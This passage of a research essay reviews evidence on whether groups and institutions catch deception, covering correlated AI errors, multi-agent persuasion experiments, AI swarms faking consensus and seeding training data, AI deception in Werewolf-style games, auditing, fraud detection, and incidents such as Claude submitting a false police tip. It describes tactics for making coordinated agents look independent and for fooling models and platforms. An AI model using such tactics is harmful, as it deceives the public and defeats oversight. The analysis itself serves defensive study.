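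Other measurements are less clear. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared confident wrong answers on difficult science questions. But models tend to favour options in certain positions, and one of the study's comparisons, based on only 12 shared errors, was no longer statistically significant after correcting for this. The evidence on open-ended questions is also disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested 25 models on such questions and found that the most similar answers often came from different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that two answers to the same question look alike even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three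 times as often, so this effect does not explain all of the similarity.

Honest mistakes are also different from lies, and none of these studies tested lies. The results matter most when someone wants to deceive AI systems and, through them, their users. A false document that fools one model will probably fool others, so the deceiver can test it on one model before releasing it. The results are less relevant to a model that lies for its own purposes, because a rival model that makes the same honest mistakes may have no reason to tell the same lie.

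### Whether AI makes people's errors more alike

If many people consult the same few AI models, their own errors may become correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. He first asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure.

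He then compared human forecasts made before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open at the time. The forecasts had moved towards those the models would have produced, but no more than expected from people learning the truth. This is weak evidence that people resisted the models' influence, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them, though politicians and voters may have more reason to do so.

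### Agents that agree in front of people

A deceiver may prefer to show people several agents that agree. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how 127 participants from Britain and the United States reacted to groups of agents. Each participant gave an opinion, discussed it in a group chat with three agents that all ran on GPT-4o, and stated their opinion again after each of four rounds. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two supported them. A third group also started with two supporters, but these changed sides one after the other.

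On questions of fact, unanimous opposition changed people's opinions fastest and furthest. It also made them more confident midway through than they were when only one agent disagreed. People whose supporters changed sides grew confident later, perhaps because each change felt like new evidence. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

Three agents running on one model are nearly three copies of one source, so their agreement deserved little more weight than one agent's opinion. But the experiment doesn't show how much extra weight people gave it. Participants who faced three opponents also read more opposing arguments than those who faced one, and nobody faced a single agent alone. Lee and Lee also measured persuasion rather than deception.

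Some participants did consider whether the agents were independent. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, these participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held their original view more firmly. Some dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and trusted the lone dissenter more. When agents changed sides without explaining why, some people became suspicious again. A deceiver would therefore do better with agents that seem to reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or with one agent that disagrees on a minor point.

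*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports what happens when agents have no instructions to persuade anybody. The experiment studied conventions, not lies. Groups of 24 saw the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired players each described the shape in one sentence and earned more if their descriptions were similar. There was no correct description, so the group had to develop a common one.

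In a group of 16 people and eight agents, the agents' contribution to the final vocabulary was 61%, adjusted for the size of each side. Equal influence per head would give 50%, so each agent had roughly one and a half times as much influence on the final words as each person. Without the adjustment, the agents' share would be about 44%, which is still more than their third of the group. This result comes from a single group.

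The agents all ran on one model, so they described the shape in similar ways before anyone had spoken. They then changed their descriptions less than the people did, and acted as a bloc although nobody had told them to coordinate. People were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, but this reluctance disappeared in the group that was three-quarters agents. The people in that group, of whom there were only six, also agreed less with the final description than people in groups with few agents did. A weaker model had much less influence, apparently because it did not keep to one description.

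Players in the experiment earned money for agreeing on a convention about a shape, which can't be true or false. People who care whether a claim is true may resist longer. The experiment still shows that copies of one model can produce correlated messages without any plan, so an observer who finds no sign of coordination can't conclude that the sources are independent.

### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026) that someone could do this deliberately to a whole public. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and work towards a common goal while varying what they say. The agents also adjust to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

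Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same text at the same times, and platforms detected them by looking for accounts too similar to be independent. Agents in a swarm could use different slang, post on different schedules and fit into different communities. One operator might run thousands of them, test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. Such a swarm would lack the signs that platforms, and the more suspicious participants in Lee and Lee's experiment, use to recognise a common origin.

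According to Schroeder and colleagues, the main danger is synthetic consensus. A swarm could introduce the same story into groups that normally disagree, such as supporters of rival parties. Agreement between rivals is unusually convincing because people assume rivals would not copy each other. Some people would then adopt what seemed to be the majority view and repeat it sincerely. An investigator who checked the accounts would find real people among them, although their belief came from the swarm's operator. This resembles an information cascade in which the operator supplies the first choices.

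The false consensus could also reach AI assistants, which learn from text on the web. Schroeder and colleagues point to a pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda", which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. They infer that the network mainly targets the software that collects text for language models. If they are right, someone who checks a story by asking an assistant may get the same operator's claims again. The design of the websites is good evidence that the network is trying to get its articles into language models, but it doesn't show how much the models have learned from them.

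Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims" that may materialise, and say the effect of swarms depends on whether platforms continue to reward popular messages of unclear origin. People may also become more sceptical, move to smaller communities or rely more on professional news organisations. Platforms have some reason to intervene because they would lose money if users left, but they also earn money from the activity that fake accounts add. The researchers acknowledge that an earlier Russian campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but argue that AI could overcome some of the limits of campaigns run by people. This is a forecast, as they don't report testing a swarm on a real public.

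A swarm might do harm even if people discovered it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators would welcome exposure, because people who know that many voices are fake may stop trusting the real ones. The earlier arithmetic supports this, since a 1% suspicion that five honest, independent sources were copies reduced the probability of their claim from 71% to 26%. A mistaken suspicion causes the same loss. An operator can therefore protect a lie by weakening the evidence against it, without persuading anyone that the lie is true.

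Most of the defences in the article are meant to establish where messages come from, so that nobody has to be appointed to decide what is true. Platforms could look continuously for unusual coordination and let outsiders audit the results. This risks flagging genuine protest movements, which also grow suddenly and repeat slogans, and operators would train their agents to imitate such movements. Platforms could also ask users to prove they are human, using cryptographic methods that keep their names private. The article notes that many people have no identity documents and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Even a perfect system of this kind would count people without checking whether their sources were independent. A thousand verified people could all pass the test and still post what the same assistant told them.

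## Whether groups detect lies better than individuals in experiments

Two people who hear the same lie may notice different things about it. One may hear a hesitation, while the other may know that the hotel in the story closed years ago. Psychologists have tested whether groups use these differences, usually by having people judge recorded statements alone or together.

### Groups that discuss a video

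Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago published the best-known of these experiments in 2015. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* describes how people watched ten video clips and judged each speaker's honesty, either alone or after discussing the clip in a group of three. In the first experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*, groups were right 61.7% of the time. Individuals were right 53.6% of the time, which is close to Bond and DePaulo's average. Nearly all of the gain came from detecting lies, where groups recognised 63.9% and individuals 51.2%.

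The gain seems to have required discussion. When Klein and Epley pooled the judgments of three people who had not talked to one another, accuracy was only 54%. Condorcet's theorem predicts only about 55% for a majority of three independent judges who are each right 53.6% of the time. People in the groups that talked must have shared something more useful than their verdicts, but the researchers could not say exactly what.

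Another of their experiments used *Golden Balls*, a British television game in which contestants have to work out whether other contestants are lying. Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* gives the prizes as up to £100,000. Groups of three were right 53.2% of the time and individuals 48.7%. With real money at stake, the groups did about as well as individuals had in the first experiment. Epley told Scientific American that the effects are small and variable.

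Even the larger gain would hardly help the boiler company. If half the statements in the first experiment were lies, the groups wrongly doubted about 40% of honest speakers. Suppose one safety report in a hundred is false. When a group with the same accuracy doubts an engineer, the chance that she is lying rises from 1% to about 1.6%, compared with about 1.2% when a single judge doubts her.

Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues (2004), in *Individual and small group accuracy in judging truthful and deceptive communication*, had already found that groups were better than individuals at judging lies but not truths. Participants watched ten students give opinions on the death penalty or smoking in public. Some judged alone, while others deliberated in groups of six, which could call a speaker honest, call him a liar or declare themselves hung. Groups that were hung more often were more accurate,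 probably because they avoided judging the most difficult speakers. For example, if a group that would judge six of ten speakers correctly declines to judge two on whom it would only be guessing, it will be right about five times out of eight, or 62.5%, without being any better at spotting lies. A company can do the same only if it can put off the decision. Group members were also more confident in their abilities afterward than people who had judged alone.

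Other experiments found no advantage. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues review two of them in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*. Culhane and colleagues found that pairs were no more accurate than individuals, and a team that included Levine found the same for groups of three to six. The second experiment used only two speakers, so its result depends heavily on who they were. If one was a liar with an honest manner, discussing that manner would not have helped anyone.

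McHaney and colleagues compared individuals, newly formed groups and established groups. The established groups judged both truths and lies more accurately than individuals did. This is mildly encouraging for institutions, where staff often know which colleague to listen to, but most of the other experiments used strangers.

### Groups of different sizes

Hamlin and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a larger group detects lies better. They had 200 people write about a real or invented holiday. Another 200 people judged whether the stories were true, and the researchers kept eight true and eight invented ones that about 60% of these people had judged correctly. Fifty more people then judged these sixteen stories and wrote their reasons.

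In the main experiment, 250 participants judged each story twice. Between the two judgments, 200 of them read the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 of the earlier fifty people, which placed them in virtual groups of 2, 6, 10 or 14. The other 50 read only a short summary of the story. Participants did not talk to one another. The set-up resembles an institution in one respect, since each participant, like a decision-maker with colleagues, read other people's opinions and then made up her own mind.

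Across all five conditions, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 66.6%.

| Size of virtual group | Right at first | Right after reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (summary only) | 61.1% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 66.3% |
| 6 | 65.4% | 68.1% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 70.9% |
| 14 | 63.6% | 67.9% |

The gain grew with group size, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18). With 50 people at each group size, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It offers little support for a large one, since the groups of 14 finished no more accurate than the groups of six.

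It is also unclear why people improved. To test whether a second look at the story was enough, Hamlin and colleagues compared the people who read summaries with those in groups of two. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and they concluded that the second look might explain part of the gain. But the people who read summaries got worse, mainly because the share of lies they recognised fell from 52.5% to 45.5%. A second look therefore seems an unlikely explanation, unless the summaries themselves made people's judgments worse, perhaps by restating invented holidays as if they were real. The study had no matching control for the larger groups, where most of the gain occurred.

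The participants could have gained much more from the advice they read, which was right about 70% of the time. If the stories were equally difficult and the advisers erred independently, the majority of 13 advisers would have been right about 93% of the time, but participants who read all 13 opinions were right only 68% of the time. They were no more likely to change their minds when more advisers disagreed with them. This fits Mercier's observation that people give too little weight to other people's estimates. A board could avoid this loss by counting its members' verdicts instead of relying on the chair's impression of them. But the researchers deliberately chose stories that most people judge correctly. A liar would choose one that most people get wrong, and counting verdicts would then make the board almost certain to be wrong.

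### False news and factual claims

Members of the public have to judge whether a claim is true more often than they have to read a speaker's face. In an experiment at Stanford University, 124 students working alone and 40 groups of three judged social media posts, half of which fact-checkers had found false. Each group discussed a post before agreeing on an answer. Groups recognised 89.5% of the false posts and individuals 82.1%, but they were almost equal on true posts, at 71% and 70%.

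In this study, groups that discussed the posts did no better than a majority vote. The researchers repeatedly drew three individuals at random and took the majority of their separate answers, which was right on 90% of the false posts and 77% of the true ones. The result probably differs from Klein and Epley's because these participants knew more at the start. If three independent judges are each right 82% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time, but three who are each right 51% of the time gain almost nothing by voting. So a vote may be enough when most people can already tell that a claim is false.

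*Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026) used more debatable stories. In the experiment, 111 Italian students rated two false and two real news items for truth from 1 to 6, then rated each again after either writing down their reasons or discussing it for six minutes in a group of three. One false story claimed that mammograms increase the risk of thyroid cancer. Accuracy rose from 3.84 to 4.35 on false stories that students discussed and from 3.88 to 4.08 on those they only wrote about, though the second increase could be due to chance. Students who discussed stories first also did better on the false story they later considered alone, so they may have learned something from the discussion that they could use again.

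With only four stories, though, the result could depend on which ones were chosen. One of the "real" items was a newspaper article claiming that repeated use of surgical masks does more harm than wearing none, and a student who doubted it may have had good reasons. Accuracy on the real stories also fell slightly, from 3.30 to 3.15. The drop was not statistically significant, but the students may partly have become more suspicious of everything.

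Discussion can also make groups less accurate. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had small groups vote on whether statements were true. Half the statements were claims by real politicians, and the rest were about politics or general knowledge. Some groups could chat before voting. Chatting made groups more accurate on statements that individuals tended to get wrong, but less accurate on those they tended to get right.

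Part of this pattern could arise even if nobody learned anything from the chat. If five people vote independently and each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they instead talk first and everyone adopts the first speaker's opinion, the group is exactly as accurate as one person, which is better than independent voting at 40% and worse at 80%. But copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people's private beliefs about the difficult statements also became more accurate after a chat, and the transcripts show them sharing facts and reasoning together.

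Lies told face to face are usually hard to detect, and Bond and DePaulo's judges recognised fewer than half of them. That difficulty may be why discussion helped Klein and Epley's groups detect lies but did little to help them recognise truths.

### When the liar belongs to the group

In all of these experiments the liar was absent while the group talked, but in *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* (Dunbar, Burgoon and colleagues, 2023), liars joined the discussion. The study used 22 mock hiring committees, nearly all made up of five students, which met by video. Two members of each committee secretly played spies for a competitor and tried to get an unqualified candidate hired. Everyone could read the candidates' CVs, but each member had interview notes on a different candidate that no one else could see, so a spy could embellish his notes and no one could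 check. The spies had two votes, so in a committee of five they needed to win over only one other member.

The honest members rated the spies as somewhat less trustworthy than other honest members but had difficulty identifying the spies. The spies' most distinctive tactic, which they had not planned, was to repeat what others had said. A liar in a committee can repeat other people's opinions, but a liar facing one listener has to supply his own. Dunbar and colleagues add that group members can let their attention wander, and that a liar in a group can say very little without seeming odd.

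### AI players

Researchers now run similar contests between language models, using party games in which a few players secretly work against the rest. In Werewolf, the werewolves know one another and kill a villager each night. Each day, the survivors talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers win if they eliminate every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they equal the villagers in number. One villager, the Seer, can secretly learn another player's role each night, so the village has some way to check what players claim.

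In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran what is probably the largest of these contests, about 31,000 eight-player games of Werewolf between leading models of February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. In an earlier contest by the French company Foaster, GPT-5 won 96.7% of its matches and, as The Decoder reports, kept deceiving villagers over several rounds. Foaster's own account, *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, describes ten matches between each pair of seven models, so GPT-5 won about 58 out of 60. These rankings compare models with each other, so they don't show whether a village is harder to fool than a single villager.

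*CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports that the werewolves consistently beat the village, whichever model plays, and attributes this mainly to the agents' poor reasoning from incomplete information. But the rules already favour the werewolves. In an eight-player game with two werewolves and no special roles, they would win 77% of the time if everyone voted at random by day. A high win rate may therefore involve very little successful deception.

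In *The Traitors*, Curvo (2025) ran a similar game with ten agents, three of them traitors. When GPT-4o played every role, only 10% of the loyal agents' votes were for a traitor, whereas random voting would have put the figure above a third at the first vote. The discussion left the loyal majority worse informed than no discussion would have, and 93% of the traitors survived to the end. With DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini in every role, just over half of the loyal agents' votes were for a traitor, and a third of the traitors survived.

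Curvo suggests that models' skill at deceiving may grow faster than their skill at detecting deception. The evidence is thin because he ran only ten games per model, and all three models are now old. Each model also played only against itself, so GPT-4o's results could reflect either good lying or poor judging.

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SocialGym*, measured deceiving and detecting deception separately by having different models play the two sides. In a game about hidden saboteurs, GPT-5-mini was the best of ten models at keeping saboteurs off its teams but only average as a saboteur. Some models had the opposite strengths. In most of the six hidden-role games, the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for the hidden opponents. Because one model filled every seat on a side, the honest players probably made many of the same mistakes. A group of different models,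 or of people, might do better.

AI players have also learned to copy. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Werewolf game in which villagers trained on the game repeated their Seer's speech word for word and correctly voted out a werewolf. Copying helped them because the Seer had checked the accusation. The same model then played Chameleon, which it had not trained on, and in which one player must hide that he alone doesn't know a secret word. As the chameleon, it repeated another player's clue and accusation. Because nobody had checked the accusation, the copying helped it hide, and all five players voted against an innocent one. Dunbar's human spies had hidden in much the same way.

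There is less evidence about AI systems that lie to groups of people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compared 35 games of Mafia, another name for Werewolf, played by GPT-4o agents with 28 games played by people. An AI system that read the transcripts had more trouble identifying the deceivers in the AI games. But it was a single reader of finished games, and people who could question the players might do better or worse. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which used a text version of the game *Among Us*, leaves groups that mix people and AI agents to future work. None of these researchers tested the most relevant case, in which an AI system lies to groups of people of different sizes.

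### Why institutions and publics may differ

Almost no one in these experiments could check a claim against outside evidence. Klein and Epley's groups could not telephone a speaker's friends, and Hamlin's participants could not ask for a hotel receipt. People usually discover lies through such evidence, so the experiments' design removed most of the advantage a large group would probably have. A more realistic test would give groups of different sizes the engineer's report, a box of valves and several weeks to investigate.

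Participants also knew they were looking for lies or false claims, except on Dunbar's hiring committees. Curvo's loyal agents even knew how many traitors there were. A purchasing office that receives a safety report gets no such warning, and its staff may never start the discussion that helped Klein and Epley's groups. In this respect, the experiments probably make groups look more alert than they are.

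The groups were also small. Discussion worked in groups of three, where everyone can speak. In a six-minute discussion like Carbone's, three people have two minutes each, while fourteen would have about 26 seconds each. A company can avoid this problem by dividing the work among its departments, but a public can't hold a single discussion. Its members talk in millions of separate conversations, and someone who knows that a claim is false may not be in the ones where people are repeating it.

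## Whether institutions check what they are told

Hamlin's participants could not ask for a hotel receipt, but an accounts department can, and usually does before it repays expenses. Institutions can demand documents, pay staff to read them and often run their own tests. These powers make an institution hard to deceive only if it uses them on the claims that matter and the evidence comes from someone other than the person it is checking.

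### What checking adds to numbers

Suppose the boiler company's laboratory buys fifty of the engineer's valves from an ordinary supplier and pressure-tests them. If 4.5% of all the valves leak, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the fifty does. One technician testing these valves is therefore almost as likely to expose the engineer as the fifty observers, who each had a 5% chance of exposing her and a 92% chance together. The technician is also unlikely to accuse an honest engineer, because sound valves pass the test. But if the engineer supplies the valves for testing, she can send only those she already knows to be sound, and the laboratory will find nothing wrong however many it tests.

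Giving one person the job of testing avoids the volunteer's dilemma, but the company then depends on her diligence and honesty. Many companies guard against a bad checker by separating duties. For example, the employee who approves a new supplier can't also send it money, so a dishonest employee has to fool or recruit a colleague. Companies also keep records that the people involved can't edit. The engineer can alter her own test results, but not the repair depot's list of leaking boilers or the bank's copy of a payment.

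Penalties matter because nobody can check everything. If an inspector examines 20% of claims and finds every lie among them, the penalty must be more than four times the gain for liars to lose on average.

Random inspections are much more likely to catch a habitual liar than someone who lies once. A company can check a sample of its staff's expense claims, but it needs a rule that someone verifies every safety report, because a single false one could get people hurt.

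### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Institutions often leave verification to an outside auditor, and the party under inspection usually chooses and pays that auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested how much this matters, run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India.

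Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the regulator. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

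The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors whose figures were closest to those of the colleges earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000. The colleges also took measurements at a sample of factories under the old system, where the auditors did not know their work might be checked.

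The table shows the approximate share of pollution readings within the legal limit near the end of the second year.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' reports | Colleges' re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| The researchers | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one, a report of compliance was true about 66% of the time under the old system and about 92% under the new one. The old figure was not much better than the 56% the regulator could have assumed without any audits.

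The false readings under the old system clustered just below the limit. For dust and soot, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a factory just inside the limit attracts less attention than one that passes by a wide margin. Even without its own measurements, a regulator might have noticed that so many factories were passing narrowly.

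Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding auditors who were more honest. It also didn't depend on sending more auditors to each factory, although the colleges did provide a second source. If the old system had required a factory to hire two auditors, both reports would probably have been false.

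Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. The reductions came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Verification changed what factories did only where a penalty was likely, and the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

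The researchers introduced their reforms together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised that change. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of their dust and soot readings just inside the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues add that the effect might weaken after two years if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

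It is also debatable whether the old system deceived anyone, because the regulator already considered the audits unreliable and barely reviewed them. The false reports still protected factories, since a regulator that only suspects a factory has no evidence to show a court. Even an institution that disbelieves a report needs reliable figures before it can act.

### The Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff ran a respected stockbroking firm in New York and an investment business that reported steady gains almost every month. The investment business was a Ponzi scheme. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large American companies and limit the risk with options, but he paid clients' withdrawals with other clients' deposits. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, almost none of which existed.

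The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had the power to demand records from Madoff and from the firms he dealt with. Its inspector general investigated why it had failed to catch him and published *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (SEC, 2009). He counted six substantial complaints between 1992 and 2008, to which the SEC responded with three examinations and two investigations.

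The first complaint to the SEC concerned two accountants who promised their investors safe, high returns and turned out to be passing the money to Madoff. The most detailed came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst whose employer had asked him to design a product that could match Madoff's returns. He wrote to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. His last submission, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about thirty warning signs, including that too few options existed for the strategy Madoff described. A hedge fund manager raised similar doubts in 2003. In 2004, SEC staff examining another investment firm found emails in which its employees had worked out that Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trading. Two more informants wrote in 2005 and 2006, one of them an investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million.

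The case supports the one-detector argument because several outsiders noticed the fraud, mostly from public information, and reported it to the institution responsible for stopping it.

The SEC's staff then put most of their questions to Madoff himself. In 1992 they examined records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds most American shares on behalf of brokers, but they got their copies from Madoff. In 2004 a team in Washington drafted a letter asking another regulator for data on his trades, but never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to review. A team in New York started a second examination the next year without knowing about the first, and learned of it from Madoff. Both teams were mainly looking for evidence that he traded ahead of his customers' orders, which he could have done only if he was actually trading. The New York team did ask a bank that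 he claimed to use, but did not follow up when the bank replied that it had no record of any such transactions in the period.

In 2006, investigators prompted by Markopolos's last submission took testimony from Madoff, who gave them his account number at the depository. He later told the inspector general that he had expected them to call the depository the following Monday and was "astonished" when they did not. The call would have shown that he did not hold the shares he reported. On 31 January 2005, his statements for a single client fund showed about $2.5 billion in shares of large American companies, but his firm's account at the depository held less than $18 million of them.

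The inspector general found no evidence that improper ties between SEC staff and Madoff influenced the work. Many of the staff were inexperienced, and Madoff was a prominent figure in the industry they regulated. The 2006 investigators also knew that colleagues had recently examined him without finding fraud. The five inquiries were not independent, since each worked largely from what Madoff chose to supply. If they had been independent, and each had a 30% chance of obtaining the depository's own records, there would have been an 83% chance that at least one did so.

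The failed examinations also helped Madoff deceive investors. When potential clients hesitated, he told them that the SEC had already examined his business. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 5% chance that a fund is fraudulent and believes that an SEC examination would catch nine frauds in ten. When she hears that the fund has passed, she should lower her estimate to about 0.5%. If examinations really catch only one fraud in ten, her estimate should still be about 4.5%. A member of the public who relies on an institution's check can therefore be easier to deceive than someone who knows that no one has checked.

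Madoff also had an auditor, a three-person practice in the New York suburbs. He had chosen and paid it himself, so it had much the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat. Its only active accountant later pleaded guilty to charges arising from audits he had not carried out properly.

### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about frauds people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. According to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), 43% of the frauds came to light through a tip, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Employees' tips thus exposed more than a fifth of the frauds. In the 2024 edition, external auditors detected only 3%.

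These figures support the view that having more people helps, because most people who give tips are observers who were not assigned to check. But the employer still has to receive the tip and act on it. The association also finds that organisations with anti-fraud controls lose less to fraud and detect it sooner, although this may partly be because well-run organisations are more likely to have such controls.

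Detection is often slow. The typical fraud lasted 12 months, and the median loss was $104,000. A few enormous frauds raised the average to about $1.5 million. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* gives a median loss of $40,000 for the third of frauds that ended within six months and $1.12 million for the 5% that lasted more than five years. A thief who goes undetected has longer to steal, but senior managers can both steal more and hide it longer, so time may not explain the whole difference.

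Losses are also larger when several insiders work together. In the 2024 edition, the median loss was $75,000 when one person committed the fraud, $135,000 when two did and $329,000 when three or more did. Collusion defeats the separation of duties, since the clerk who creates a false supplier and the manager who approves its invoices no longer check each other. But large frauds may also need more people, so the figures don't show that adding an accomplice to a given fraud would nearly double the loss.

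A more basic limitation of the survey is that it includes only frauds someone found. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales have studied both who exposes fraud at large companies and how much remains hidden. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, industry-specific regulators 13%, auditors 10%, and the SEC only 7%.

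Money seems to matter to whistleblowers. Under American law, someone who reports a fraud against the government can claim a share of the money the government recovers. This mostly applies in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, but only 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap is large. It suggests that a company that wants its technicians to speak up may benefit more from offering a reward than from hiring another auditor.

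In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated how many frauds go undetected. They used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, and these auditors, investors and the press all examined them with unusual suspicion. Assuming these clients were no more dishonest than other companies, the additional frauds found among them indicate how many go undetected elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues conclude that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that roughly 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

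This estimate overstates the amount of hidden fraud if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, and understates it if the new auditors also missed some frauds. Even so, a detection rate near one third is low for companies watched by auditors, regulators, journalists and thousands of shareholders. If each observer had even a small independent chance of exposing the fraud, the one-detector formula would give a considerably higher rate.

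### False claims that AI systems supply

Police forces have recently dealt with false claims from AI systems, with very different results in two cases. In July 2026, Anthropic set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July the model filled in the site's form and indicated it might have information about one of the killings. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

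The police did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after its model submitted the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The false claim did little harm to the police, but they depended on the company responsible for it to learn where it came from. The website had kept a record of the tip, which only Anthropic could link to an AI system.

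Labelling a message as spam also doesn't verify it. The label takes almost no effort and works on messages that look like rubbish, but a detective would need to check a plausible tip with a name and an address. If each check took two hours, a thousand such tips would occupy one detective for about a year, while an AI system could write them in minutes. A police force could protect itself by discarding more tips unread, but it would then lose some real ones. Nothing in the reports suggests that Claude was trying to mislead anyone, but someone who wanted to obstruct an investigation could use the same form.

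The second case is the football ban that a reader raised in response to the LessWrong post. In October 2025, a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The police's evidence included a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told Members of Parliament that the mistake came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he corrected this and said it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

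This was an error, not a deception, since Copilot had nothing to gain from inventing the match. Nobody at the police force appears to have known that the match was invented. But the case shows how little an AI system would have needed to do to mislead them deliberately. Any list of past fixtures would have exposed the mistake in a minute, but neither the force nor the committee consulted one before the ban. The official who inspects police forces in England and Wales blamed confirmation bias, because the force had looked for evidence that supported the ban it wanted.

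The Philadelphia tip came from a stranger, through a channel where the police expect nonsense. The invented match came from a tool the police were using for their own research, and it supported what they already thought. Two cases can't establish a rule, but it would be natural for institutions to question outsiders more than their own tools. The politician in the LessWrong scenario also trusts her own assistant too readily.

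### Checking an AI developer

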